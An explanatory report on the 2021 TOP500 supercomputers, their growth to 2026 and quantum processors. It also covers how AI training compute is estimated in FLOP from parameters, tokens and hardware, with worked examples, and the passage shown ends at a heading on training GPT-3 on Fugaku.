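# Supercomputers and quantum processors in 2021, and the computing power available for training AI

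## How computing power is counted, and what a training run needs

In 2021 Japan's Fugaku still led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. TOP500's *November 2021* (2021) listed it with the same score as a year earlier (TOP500, 2020). IBM announced Eagle, a quantum processor with 127 qubits. Kahn (2021) reported in *IBM debuts quantum machine it says no standard computer can match* that it was the company's largest to date. Companies were also building large clusters of AI chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the leading company-owned systems became 2.7 times as fast every year between 2019 and early 2025.

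Each of these machines has its own measure of progress, and some of these measures are much more relevant to AI training than others. An AI model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts its training data well. For a language model, the data are tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Nearly all the work of training is multiplication and addition, so the operations can be counted.

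### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Sources use the terms inconsistently. TOP500 uses "petaflops" for a speed, while the paper that introduced GPT-3 uses "flops" for a total.

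A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10^18. Some papers measure work in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine running at one petaflop/s completes in a day, which is 10^15 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, counts this step as two FLOP, as chip makers generally do in their specifications. Some measuring software counts it as one, which can halve the total.

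### Precision

Precision is the number of bits that a computer uses to store each number. The usual 64-bit format has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 52 for the digits. Its nearest value to one third is 0.33333333333333331, which is correct to sixteen decimal places. The standard 16-bit format has only 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the digits, and its nearest value is 0.33325195, correct to three places. Its range is also smaller, with a maximum of 65,504 compared with about 1.8 × 10^308 in the 64-bit format. A second 16-bit format, bfloat16, has less room for digits but a wider range, and AI developers often prefer it.

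A long physical simulation can need the extra digits, because rounding errors build up from step to step. Neural networks tolerate coarser numbers, which chips can process much faster. For the chips that AI papers used in 2021, Epoch AI gives an average peak of 1.05 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 64 bits, 6.47 × 10^13 at 32 bits and 3.66 × 10^14 at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is about 35 times the 64-bit one, so a speed in FLOP/s means little unless the precision is given. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that going down to 8 bits typically doubles the speed again. It describes 16 bits as the industry standard for training, at least among developers who publish their methods.

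### Accelerators, memory and the network

An accelerator is a chip built for many parallel operations, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. These chips suit training because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the individual products do not depend on one another. To decide whether an unfamiliar chip is an accelerator, Pilz and colleagues look for support for low-precision formats, circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers, and memory that can deliver data quickly.

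Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a chip can move to and from its memory each second. It matters because the chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle when data arrive late. In some applications, bandwidth rather than processing speed limits performance. Epoch AI notes that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic.

Large models also have to be split across many chips. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes. The larger version of Nvidia's A100, a widely used accelerator in 2021, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone require five of them, and training needs more memory for intermediate results. The chips must exchange data throughout the run over a network, which is slower than a chip's own memory, and some calculations must wait for others to finish.

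Utilisation is the share of a machine's peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% on single GPUs running image-recognition networks. For large models on many chips, its guide lists about 25% for GPT-3, 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximise utilisation, and 56.5% for Google's language model LaMDA. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so two clusters with identical chips can differ threefold in how much training they do in the same time.

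### Training compute, counted from the model

Training compute is the sum of all the FLOP spent on training one model. For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 comes from two stages. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how the parameters should change. It takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter per token, because at each layer of the network the computer calculates both how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs.

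GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, because it uses the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters. This equals 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or almost ten years on a machine that sustains one petaflop/s.

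Parameters and tokens count equally in the formula, so training a small model can take more computation than training a large one. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses the formula to estimate its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the GPT-3 total.

The formula leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it typically made up less than 10% of the total computation for the models they analysed. Erben and colleagues tested the formula on a later and much bigger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where about 5% of the training involved texts of 131,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed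 count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Training mainly on very long texts would require the detailed count.

Mixture-of-experts models can lead to a larger error. They use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should include only these active parameters. Trinity Large, another model in the *UberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the total about thirtyfold.

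The formula also needs a correction for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates several answers to each problem and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generating the answers, another for running them through a reference model, and the usual 6 FLOP for the training step. If the reference model is the same size, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, so the uncorrected formula would leave out two fifths of the computation.

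### Compute, counted from the hardware

The second formula starts from the machines:

**compute delivered = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

The peak must match the precision used in training. Data sheets for recent Nvidia chips also list a higher peak that assumes many of the parameters are zero, but Epoch AI considers that figure relevant only to running finished models.

With Epoch AI's 16-bit average for 2021 and its suggested utilisation of 30% for large language models, one chip delivers about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Training GPT-3 on that chip would take 91 years. A thousand such chips would need 33 days if utilisation stayed at 30%, which depends heavily on the network connecting them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), by a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, estimates from measured speeds that GPT-3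 would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s.

The same paper projects that training a model with a trillion parameters on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days on 3,072 A100s, each achieving 163 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas the formula based on parameters gives 2.7 × 10^24. The totals differ because the team's software saved memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass. The chips therefore performed 8 FLOP per parameter per token, of which the training itself required only 6. They ran at about 52% of their peak speed if all operations are counted, and about 39% if only the required ones are. It is not always clear which count a published utilisation rate uses.

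When developers disclose the necessary details, the two methods usually give similar results. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found a difference of no more than a factor of two, even where some inputs were guesses. The count from the model is available before training starts if the plan is fixed. The count from the hardware covers every technique that runs on the developer's own chips, including generating answers in reinforcement learning, but it does not show how much each one used. European regulators accept either method. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. GPT-3's training used about a thirtieth of that amount.

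### Qubits and gates

Neither formula applies to a quantum processor. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and gives a definite 0 or 1 only when measured. A quantum gate is an operation on one or more qubits. In IBM's processors, each gate is a tuned microwave pulse, according to the company's *Eagle's quantum performance progress*. Pulses are imperfect, signals leak between neighbouring circuits, and qubits lose their state quickly, so every gate has some chance of going wrong, called the gate error rate. At a rate of 1%, a sequence of 100 gates finishes without an error 37% of the time, and a sequence of 1,000 gates about once in 23,000 attempts. Error correction addresses this by encoding one reliable logical qubit in many unreliable physical ones, but it works only if the hardware's error rates are below a threshold.

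A quantum gate changes the joint state of the qubits it acts on. It does not add or multiply two stored decimal numbers, so gates per second cannot be counted as FLOP/s. IBM states speed in circuit layer operations per second (CLOPS), a measure it introduced in November 2021, as Signal Integrity Journal reported. A layer is a set of gates that can run at the same time on different qubits. One version of IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor reached 2,400 CLOPS, a figure that cannot be converted to FLOP/s. IBM publishes CLOPS alongside the number of qubits and the "quantum volume", a measure of how accurately a processor runs its circuits.

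### Growth factors and doubling times

Writers on computing hardware describe growth either by a factor per year or by the time that a quantity takes to double. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then

**doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *g***

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a factor of 2.5 this is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or nine months. Growth of 49% a year means a factor of 1.49. The rates below come from Pilz and colleagues and from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the group updated in November 2026; the last column extends each rate over five years.

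| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5 | 5.2 months | 3,125 |
| Speed of leading AI clusters at 16 bits, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 2.5 | 9 months | 98 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 7 |

Small differences in the yearly growth factor become very large within a few years. The factors for separate sources of growth also multiply. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading clusters and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, and 1.6 × 1.6 is roughly the 2.5 in the table.

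The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate a growth rate from two known training runs. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3, or 10.6 doublings. The GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, 62 months before Grok 4, so training compute doubled every 5.8 months on average, which means it grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models as a group grows by a factor of 5 a year, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 6.

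## The fastest supercomputers of 2021 and the growth of the TOP500

The TOP500 has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on a program called High Performance Linpack (HPL). It is the longest record of the fastest computers that uses the same measure throughout. The combined speed of the 500 machines grew about 1.45-fold a year between November 2021 and November 2026, while that of the leading AI clusters grew 2.5-fold a year up to early 2025.

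### How High Performance Linpack works

HPL solves a dense system of linear equations in 64-bit precision. A small system has two equations, such as 2x + 3y = 13 and 4x + y = 11. Subtracting twice the first from the second removes x and leaves −5y = −15, so y is 3 and x is 2. In a dense system, nearly every unknown appears in every equation. HPL uses the same method on millions of equations:

1. The program generates random coefficients for *n* equations with *n* unknowns and spreads them over the machine's processors.
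2. It takes the equation with the largest coefficient for the first unknown, which keeps rounding errors small, and subtracts multiples of it from all the others, so that the first unknown disappears from them.
3. It repeats this with the remaining equations until only one equation with one unknown is left.
4. It solves that equation and works backwards, using each value to find the next.
5. It inserts the solution into the original equations and checks that the error is small enough for 64-bit arithmetic.

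When *m* equations remain, removing one unknown changes about *m*² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Adding up 2*m*² for every *m* from *n* down to 1 gives about ⅔*n*³ operations. The score is this number divided by the running time.

Operators choose *n*, usually making it large enough to fill most of the memory. Doubling *n* multiplies the data by four but the arithmetic by eight, so in larger problems the processors spend less of their time waiting for data. The coefficients of 20 million equations, for example, would take up 3.2 petabytes at eight bytes each. Fugaku has about 5.5 petabytes of memory, according to figures in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025). Solving the equations would require 5.3 × 10^21 operations, which Fugaku could complete in about 3 hours and 20 minutes at its official speed.

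Owners run the benchmark themselves and submit the result voluntarily. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) note in *Green HPC* that there are almost no independent checks.

### Measured speed and theoretical peak

TOP500 publishes a second figure for each machine, the theoretical peak, which comes from the specifications of its processors:

**theoretical peak = cores × clock rate × operations per core in each clock cycle**

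A core is a part of a processor that can carry out its own instructions. Fugaku has 7,630,848 cores running at 2.2 billion cycles per second, and each can complete 32 64-bit operations per cycle. Multiplying these numbers gives a peak speed of 537 petaflop/s. Fugaku's measured speed is 442 petaflop/s, or 82% of the peak. It falls short mainly because processors spend time exchanging data and waiting, especially near the end of the run, when few equations remain to divide among so many cores. TOP500 calculates the peak from the advertised clock rate, which some processors can temporarily exceed, so the peak is not quite a physical maximum.

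The ten fastest machines of November 2021 achieved between 61% and 82% of their peak performance. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, achieved only 51% in June 2026. Benhari and colleagues found that the average for the whole list declined slightly. They attribute this to machines that combine different kinds of processor, which are harder to program well.

Even a high share is a poor guide to performance on other programs, because engineers tune the leading machines heavily for HPL. TOP500 also publishes results for the High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark, which solves equations that each contain only a few of the unknowns, as many physical simulations do. Solving them requires little arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. Fugaku reached 16 petaflop/s on HPCG, under 4% of its HPL score. China's LineShine, which led both rankings in 2026,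 reached 22 petaflop/s, or 1% of its HPL score.

### The two lists of 2021

Fugaku, at the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Kobe, took first place in June 2020 with 416 petaflop/s. Its operators added hardware and raised the score to 442 petaflop/s that November, enough to lead both 2021 lists. Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, was the only newcomer to the top ten in June, entering in fifth place. In November its operators raised its score to 70.9 petaflop/s, and Microsoft's Voyager-EUS2 entered in tenth place. The other eight machines had been in the top ten a year earlier, with the same scores.

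The figures for November 2021 come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2021). Speeds are in petaflop/s and power is in megawatts.

| Rank | Machine | Owner or site | Cores | Measured speed | Theoretical peak | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fugaku | RIKEN, Japan | 7,630,848 | 442.0 | 537.2 | 29.9 |
| 2 | Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 2,414,592 | 148.6 | 200.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 | Sierra | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1,572,480 | 94.6 | 125.7 | 7.4 |
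| 4 | Sunway TaihuLight | National Supercomputing Center, Wuxi, China | 10,649,600 | 93.0 | 125.4 | 15.4 |
| 5 | Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US | 761,856 | 70.9 | 93.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | Selene | Nvidia, US | 555,520 | 63.5 | 79.2 | 2.6 |
| 7 | Tianhe-2A | National Supercomputer Center, Guangzhou, China | 4,981,760 | 61.4 | 100.7 | 18.5 |
| 8 | JUWELS Booster Module | Forschungszentrum Jülich, Germany | 449,280 | 44.1 | 71.0 | 1.8 |
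| 9 | HPC5 | Eni, Italy | 669,760 | 35.5 | 51.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | Voyager-EUS2 | Microsoft Azure, US | 253,440 | 30.1 | 39.5 | not listed |

The number of cores is a poor guide to speed, because cores differ greatly. TaihuLight had 14 times as many cores as Perlmutter but was only about 30% faster. Perlmutter got most of its speed from Nvidia's A100 accelerators, whereas Fugaku and TaihuLight had no accelerators. Altogether, 151 of the 500 machines used them.

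The combined speed of the machines on the list grew 25% in a year, from 2.43 exaflop/s in November 2020 to 2.79 in June 2021 and 3.04 in November 2021. The speed needed to enter the list also rose 25%, from 1.32 to 1.65 petaflop/s. This growth was slow compared with earlier years. TOP500 had already described a "flattening performance growth curve" in November 2020, when the list had the fewest new machines since it began.

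The TOP500 lists understated progress in 2021 because they did not include Frontier or several reported Chinese machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was installing Frontier, which many people expected to be the first machine to exceed one exaflop/s at 64 bits, but it missed the deadline for the November list. The Chinese machines reportedly ran at about that speed, but their owners submitted no results. Some publications had called Fugaku the first exascale machine, but only because of its speed at lower precision.

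### From Frontier to LineShine

Frontier took the lead in June 2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s, two and a half times Fugaku's score, and its operators later raised this to 1.353. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, replaced it in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflop/s. A year later, a new measurement raised El Capitan's score to 1.809, and Germany's JUPITER Booster reached 1.000. JUPITER was the fourth listed machine to reach one exaflop/s and the first outside the United States, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

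LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, then entered the list in first place in June 2026, with 2.198 exaflop/s. No Chinese machine had led since 2017. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it draws 42.2 megawatts and reaches 80% of its theoretical peak speed. It has no accelerators, and its 13.8 million cores are in Chinese-designed general-purpose processors with 304 cores each. In *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, on the Chinese news site Guancha, 翁 (2026) explains that the centre could not use American GPUs because of US export controls.

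The November 2026 list had the same top ten machines in the same order. Fugaku was still ninth, with its 2020 score. Only 27 of the 500 machines were new, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The fastest of them was South Korea's Hangang, in twelfth place with 342.6 petaflop/s. 翁 reported a combined speed of 19.57 exaflop/s, up 4.4% in six months.

In the previous half-year, by contrast, the combined speed rose by a quarter, from 14.99 exaflop/s in November 2025 to 18.74 exaflop/s in June 2026. The combined scores of LineShine and HPC7, a new machine at the Italian energy company Eni, equalled about three quarters of that increase. The top ten machines' share of the total rose from 36% in November 2021 to half in November 2026.

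### Annual growth before and after 2021

From November 2021 to November 2026 the leading score rose from 442 petaflop/s to 2.198 exaflop/s, a factor of 4.97. The fifth root gives the annual growth:

4.97^(1/5) = 1.38

The list's total performance grew by a factor of 19.57 / 3.04 = 6.44, or 1.45 a year. At these rates, the leader's performance doubled every 2.2 years and the total every 1.9 years.

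The growth rate of the top score depends heavily on the dates chosen, because first place changes hands only every few years, while the combined score of all 500 systems grows more steadily. Frontier arrived seven months after the start of this period and provided more than half of the top score's growth, measured in doublings. From Frontier's debut in June 2022 to LineShine's in June 2026, the top score doubled, growing 1.19-fold a year.

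The minimum performance for entry to the list grew much more slowly, from 1.65 to 2.857 petaflop/s in the five years, or 1.12-fold a year. The minimum for the top hundred rose from 4.79 to 21.85 petaflop/s by June 2026, or 1.39-fold a year. Growth was therefore slowest among the smaller machines, as one would expect when few new machines join the list.

*Green HPC*, by Benhari and colleagues, gives an average doubling time of 1.87 years for measured speed over the history of the TOP500, equivalent to 1.45-fold growth a year. It does not tie this figure to the fastest machine, and its data suggest a higher rate for that machine. Pilz and colleagues quote the figure as the rate for the fastest machine between 1994 and 2023, which would make growth in the top speed since 2021 only slightly below normal. The following table converts the growth factors in *Green HPC* for three four-year periods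 to annual rates and compares them with the latest five years.

| Period (November to November) | Fastest machine, growth per year | Sum of the list, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 1.91 | 1.63 |
| 2014–2018 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| 2018–2022 | 1.66 | 1.36 |
| 2021–2026 | 1.38 | 1.45 |

From 2010 to 2022, the fastest machine improved 430-fold, or 1.66-fold a year. Benhari and colleagues found that growth was faster before the second half of 2013 than after it, so average growth of 1.45-fold a year for the fastest machine since 1994 is hard to reconcile with their results. That rate fits the list as a whole since 2014 much better. By this comparison, the fastest machine's growth has slowed considerably, while the list's total performance has grown at roughly the same pace for twelve years.

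If the top score had grown 1.91-fold a year from November 2021, as it did before growth slowed in the early 2010s, it would have reached about 11 exaflop/s by November 2026, five times LineShine's result.

HPL may also overstate progress on problems that depend on moving data. Benhari and colleagues compared it with a benchmark from the Graph500 ranking that involves searching large networks of connected points. Between 2018 and 2022, the best HPL score rose 7.7-fold, while the best score on the Graph500 benchmark rose only 3.3-fold.

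### Why growth slowed

**The end of Dennard scaling.** Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors allowed faster chips at no extra cost in power. A transistor's power is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock rate. If engineers made it 1.4 times smaller in each direction, the capacitance and the voltage both fell by a factor of 1.4, and the clock rate could rise by the same factor. The power per transistor then halved:

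(1 / 1.4) × (1 / 1.4²) × 1.4 ≈ 1/2

Under Dennard scaling, twice as many transistors fitted on the same area and each used half the power, so the chip used no more power overall. Transistors leak too much current at very low voltages, so this scaling ended when designers could not lower the voltage much further. At a constant voltage, shrinking the transistors and raising the clock rate as before leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. Designers stopped raising the clock rate and added cores instead.

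LineShine's clock is 30% slower than Fugaku's, at 1.55 billion cycles per second, but its peak speed is higher because it has 1.8 times as many cores and each completes four times as many operations per cycle. Its measured speed is 4.97 times Fugaku's because it uses 1.41 times as much power and performs 3.5 times as much computation per watt.

The evidence supports power as a lasting limit on growth, although the timing is imprecise. Benhari and colleagues cite a 2015 study by the TOP500's compilers, Erich Strohmaier and colleagues, which dates the slowdown to 2008, and later work by Dejan Milojicic and colleagues, which attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. Benhari and colleagues themselves date the slowdown to 2013. The spread of accelerators, which do more arithmetic per watt, may have delayed the effect.

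Their data on electricity fit this explanation. The average consumption of the leading machines hardly changed between 2014 and 2018, when the top score grew 1.43-fold a year. Consumption then doubled by 2022, and growth in the top score recovered to 1.66-fold a year. Efficiency has since become harder to improve. The best result on the Green500, which ranks the same computers by speed per watt, rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, or 1.31-fold a year. By June 2026 it was only 12% higher, at 73.3 billion, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

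**Public budgets.** Governments paid for most of the machines that have led the TOP500. Pilz and colleagues write that the budgets for such projects grew only slowly, while companies rapidly increased their spending on AI. The 2025 paper by Benhari and colleagues also mentions funding as one reason for the falling number of new systems. Neither paper tracks budgets over time, so the evidence is indirect. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 16-bit speed of the leading AI machines grew 1.9-fold a year for governments and universities and 2.7-fold a year for companies. Slow budget growth is a plausible reason for that gap. It could explain why the TOP500 itself slowed after 2013 only if budgets had grown faster before then, which is undocumented.

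Machines on the TOP500 are being replaced more slowly than they used to be. Over the list's whole history, a machine stayed on it for 1.4 years on average. In 2025, Benhari and colleagues found that turnover had fallen markedly after 2010 and that only about 100 new machines a year had entered since 2020. At that rate, replacing all 500 takes five years. They therefore expected that lifetimes would not get any longer, but the November 2026 list, with only 27 newcomers, suggests otherwise. At two such lists a year, replacing all 500 machines would take more than nine years.

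Old machines slow growth most in the lower ranks, which matches the slow rise in the minimum performance needed to enter the list. They affect the list's total performance less, since half of it comes from ten machines. The number of newcomers does not directly measure how long owners keep their computers. If an owner replaces a machine and does not submit the new one, the old entry can stay on the list until faster machines push it out.

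China had 212 machines on the list in November 2020, more than any other country. By November 2026 it had 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), while the United States had gone from 113 to 163. Pilz and colleagues write that Chinese owners stopped reporting systems in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid American sanctions. LineShine, which ranked first in November 2026, was an exception.

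The Chinese omissions distort the ranking, but they do not explain the slow growth at the top. If one of the exascale machines reported in 2021 had entered the list that November with 1 exaflop/s, the leading score would have grown only 1.17-fold a year to 2026, instead of 1.38-fold. The effect on the combined score of all listed machines depends on how much is missing. If unlisted Chinese machines would have added a quarter to the 2026 total and nothing to the 2021 total, annual growth would have been 1.52-fold instead of 1.45-fold, still below the rate of 2010 to 2014.

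Unlisted company machines could make a much larger difference. Pilz and colleagues explain that an HPL run takes computers and engineers away from profitable work, and that companies prefer not to reveal the size of their largest systems to competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, likewise calls the benchmark a distraction for the owners of private clusters. Microsoft did submit Eagle, a cloud machine that shares its name with IBM's quantum processor, and it reached 561 petaflop/s with 14,400 Nvidia H100 accelerators. At the same speed per chip, the 200,000 accelerators in xAI's unlisted Colossus cluster as of March 2025 would score about 7.8 exaflop/s. That is more than three times LineShine's result, although a cluster of that size might lose some speed to its network.

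翁 quotes the TOP500 organisers' view, first reported by Network World, that growth has moved to "AI factories" and from capability systems to capacity systems. A capability system is built to solve the largest possible single problem. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), from the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы, explains that capacity systems handle large volumes of work for many users. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the record low number of newcomers to AI data centres that "soak up new hardware".

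There is good evidence that most new capacity is being built outside the list. The TOP500 grew by 4.4% in half a year, while Epoch AI estimated that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. It is less clear that AI companies are taking chips that supercomputing centres would otherwise have bought. The number of listed machines with accelerators rose from 255 to 277 between November 2025 and June 2026, and 107 of these used Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100. Hangang, the fastest newcomer in November 2026, also uses Nvidia accelerators. Some centres may have paid more or waited longer for their chips, but the TOP500 does not collect the data on orders and prices needed to establish this.

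## What a supercomputer's rank says about its use for training

On the TOP500 of November 2026, Fugaku ranked ninth with 442 petaflop/s and Switzerland's Alps ranked tenth with 435. At 16 bits, the usual precision for training, Fugaku's 158,976 processors have a combined peak of 2.1 exaflop/s, while the roughly 10,400 Nvidia chips used for Alps's ranked result have a combined peak of about 10.3 exaflop/s, nearly five times as much.

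Sometimes a machine with a lower HPL score has a higher 16-bit peak. LineShine's HPL score is four times that of Microsoft's Eagle, but Eagle's 14,400 H100s have a 16-bit peak of 14.2 exaflop/s, compared with 10.9 exaflop/s for the 45,360 processors in LineShine's ranked run. HPL requires 64-bit accuracy, and chips differ widely in how much speed they gain from shorter numbers. The processors in Fugaku and LineShine are four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, while the H100 is about 15 times as fast.

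### HPL-MxP: low precision first, then corrections

HPL-MxP solves the same kind of dense equations as HPL, and the answer must be just as accurate, but its rules allow lower precision during elimination, the long stage that removes one unknown after another. The program then corrects the answer by iterative refinement.

The two equations from the previous section, 2x + 3y = 13 and 4x + y = 11, illustrate this. Suppose that coarse arithmetic gives x = 1.9 and y = 3.1. The program puts these values into the original equations at 64 bits and gets 13.1 and 10.7, so the right-hand sides differ from the results by −0.1 and 0.3. It solves the same equations again with these two errors on the right:

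2a + 3b = −0.1 and 4a + b = 0.3

The solution is a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. Adding these corrections gives x = 2 and y = 3, the exact answer. In a real run the corrections also contain rounding errors, so the program repeats the process until the remaining error is small enough.

Refinement takes little computation because the program reuses the results of the elimination. Each correction takes about 4*n*² operations for *n* equations, while the elimination takes ⅔*n*³. With 20 million equations, that is 1.6 × 10^15 operations per correction and 5.3 × 10^21 for the elimination, so nearly all the work happens in low precision. As with HPL, the score is ⅔*n*³ divided by the total running time. The benchmark also generates unusually well-behaved equations, which a program can solve without searching for the largest coefficient at each step.

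Fugaku reached 2.004 exaflop/s on this benchmark in 2021, according to Fujitsu's *Japan's Fugaku Retains Title as World's Fastest Supercomputer for fourth consecutive term* (2021). That is 4.5 times its HPL score and 93% of its 16-bit peak. The table compares Fugaku with the leading machines of 2026, using scores from TOP500. The leaders' scores were the same in November as in June. Speeds in the table are in petaflop/s.

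| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | HPL-MxP divided by HPL | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 7,920 | 3.6 | 22.0 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 16,700 | 9.2 | 17.4 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 11,400 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 11,600 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Fugaku (2021 scores) | 442 | 2,004 | 4.5 | 16.0 |

LineShine leads on HPL but is fourth on HPL-MxP, with less than half of El Capitan's score. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, gains even more from low precision than the American machines. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) reported that it reached 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, which is 24.4 times its HPL score. LineShine is about 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 at 64 bits but only 2.4 times as fast in mixed precision.

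The gap between 64-bit speed and AI speed may widen. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) attributes a collapse in the 64-bit speed of new chips to the expansion of 8-bit circuits for AI. It proposes using the 8-bit circuits to obtain 64-bit results, by splitting each long number into several short ones, multiplying those and reassembling the product. If that became common in HPL runs, 64-bit scores would again follow the speed of AI hardware. The proposal leaves open how much overhead the splitting would add.

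### HPCG: a test of memory

HPCG represents problems such as the flow of heat through a solid block. The program divides the block into a three-dimensional grid. The equation for the temperature at each point directly involves only that point and its 26 nearest neighbours, so it has at most 27 coefficients, even if the grid has billions of points. The program solves these equations with the conjugate gradient method, which gives the benchmark its name. It starts with a guess and improves it in steps, choosing the direction of each step so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones.

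In each step, the processor reads a coefficient, multiplies it by one value and adds the result to a running total. That is 2 FLOP for about 12 bytes from memory: 8 for the coefficient and typically 4 for its position. Memory bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling. *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021) gives a bandwidth of 256 gigabytes per second for each of the four groups of cores in Fugaku's A64FX processor. For the whole machine this comes to

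158,976 × 4 × 256 gigabytes/s ≈ 163 petabytes/s

At one FLOP for every six bytes, the limit is about 27 petaflop/s, and Fugaku achieved 16. Faster arithmetic would hardly have helped.

The same calculation explains why Fugaku still ranked third on HPCG in 2026. LineShine's HPL score is five times Fugaku's, but its memory bandwidth is only about 11% higher, and its HPCG score is 38% higher. In TOP500's November 2021 results, Japan's Earth Simulator was 48th on HPL but tenth on HPCG. Its HPCG score was 7.5% of its HPL score, compared with 2% for Summit.

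Training depends much less on memory speed than HPCG does, because it reuses the numbers it fetches. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 tables of 16-bit numbers takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP but moves only about 100 megabytes if the chip reads or writes each table once. That is over 1,300 FLOP per byte, and the A64FX needs only about 13 to keep its 16-bit circuits busy. Other parts of training, such as rescaling intermediate results and updating the parameters, perform only a few operations on each number and run at speeds closer to HPCG's, so training as a whole falls between the two benchmarks.

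### GPT-3 on Fugaku

Dividing GPT-3's training compute by Fugaku's benchmark scores gives very different training times:

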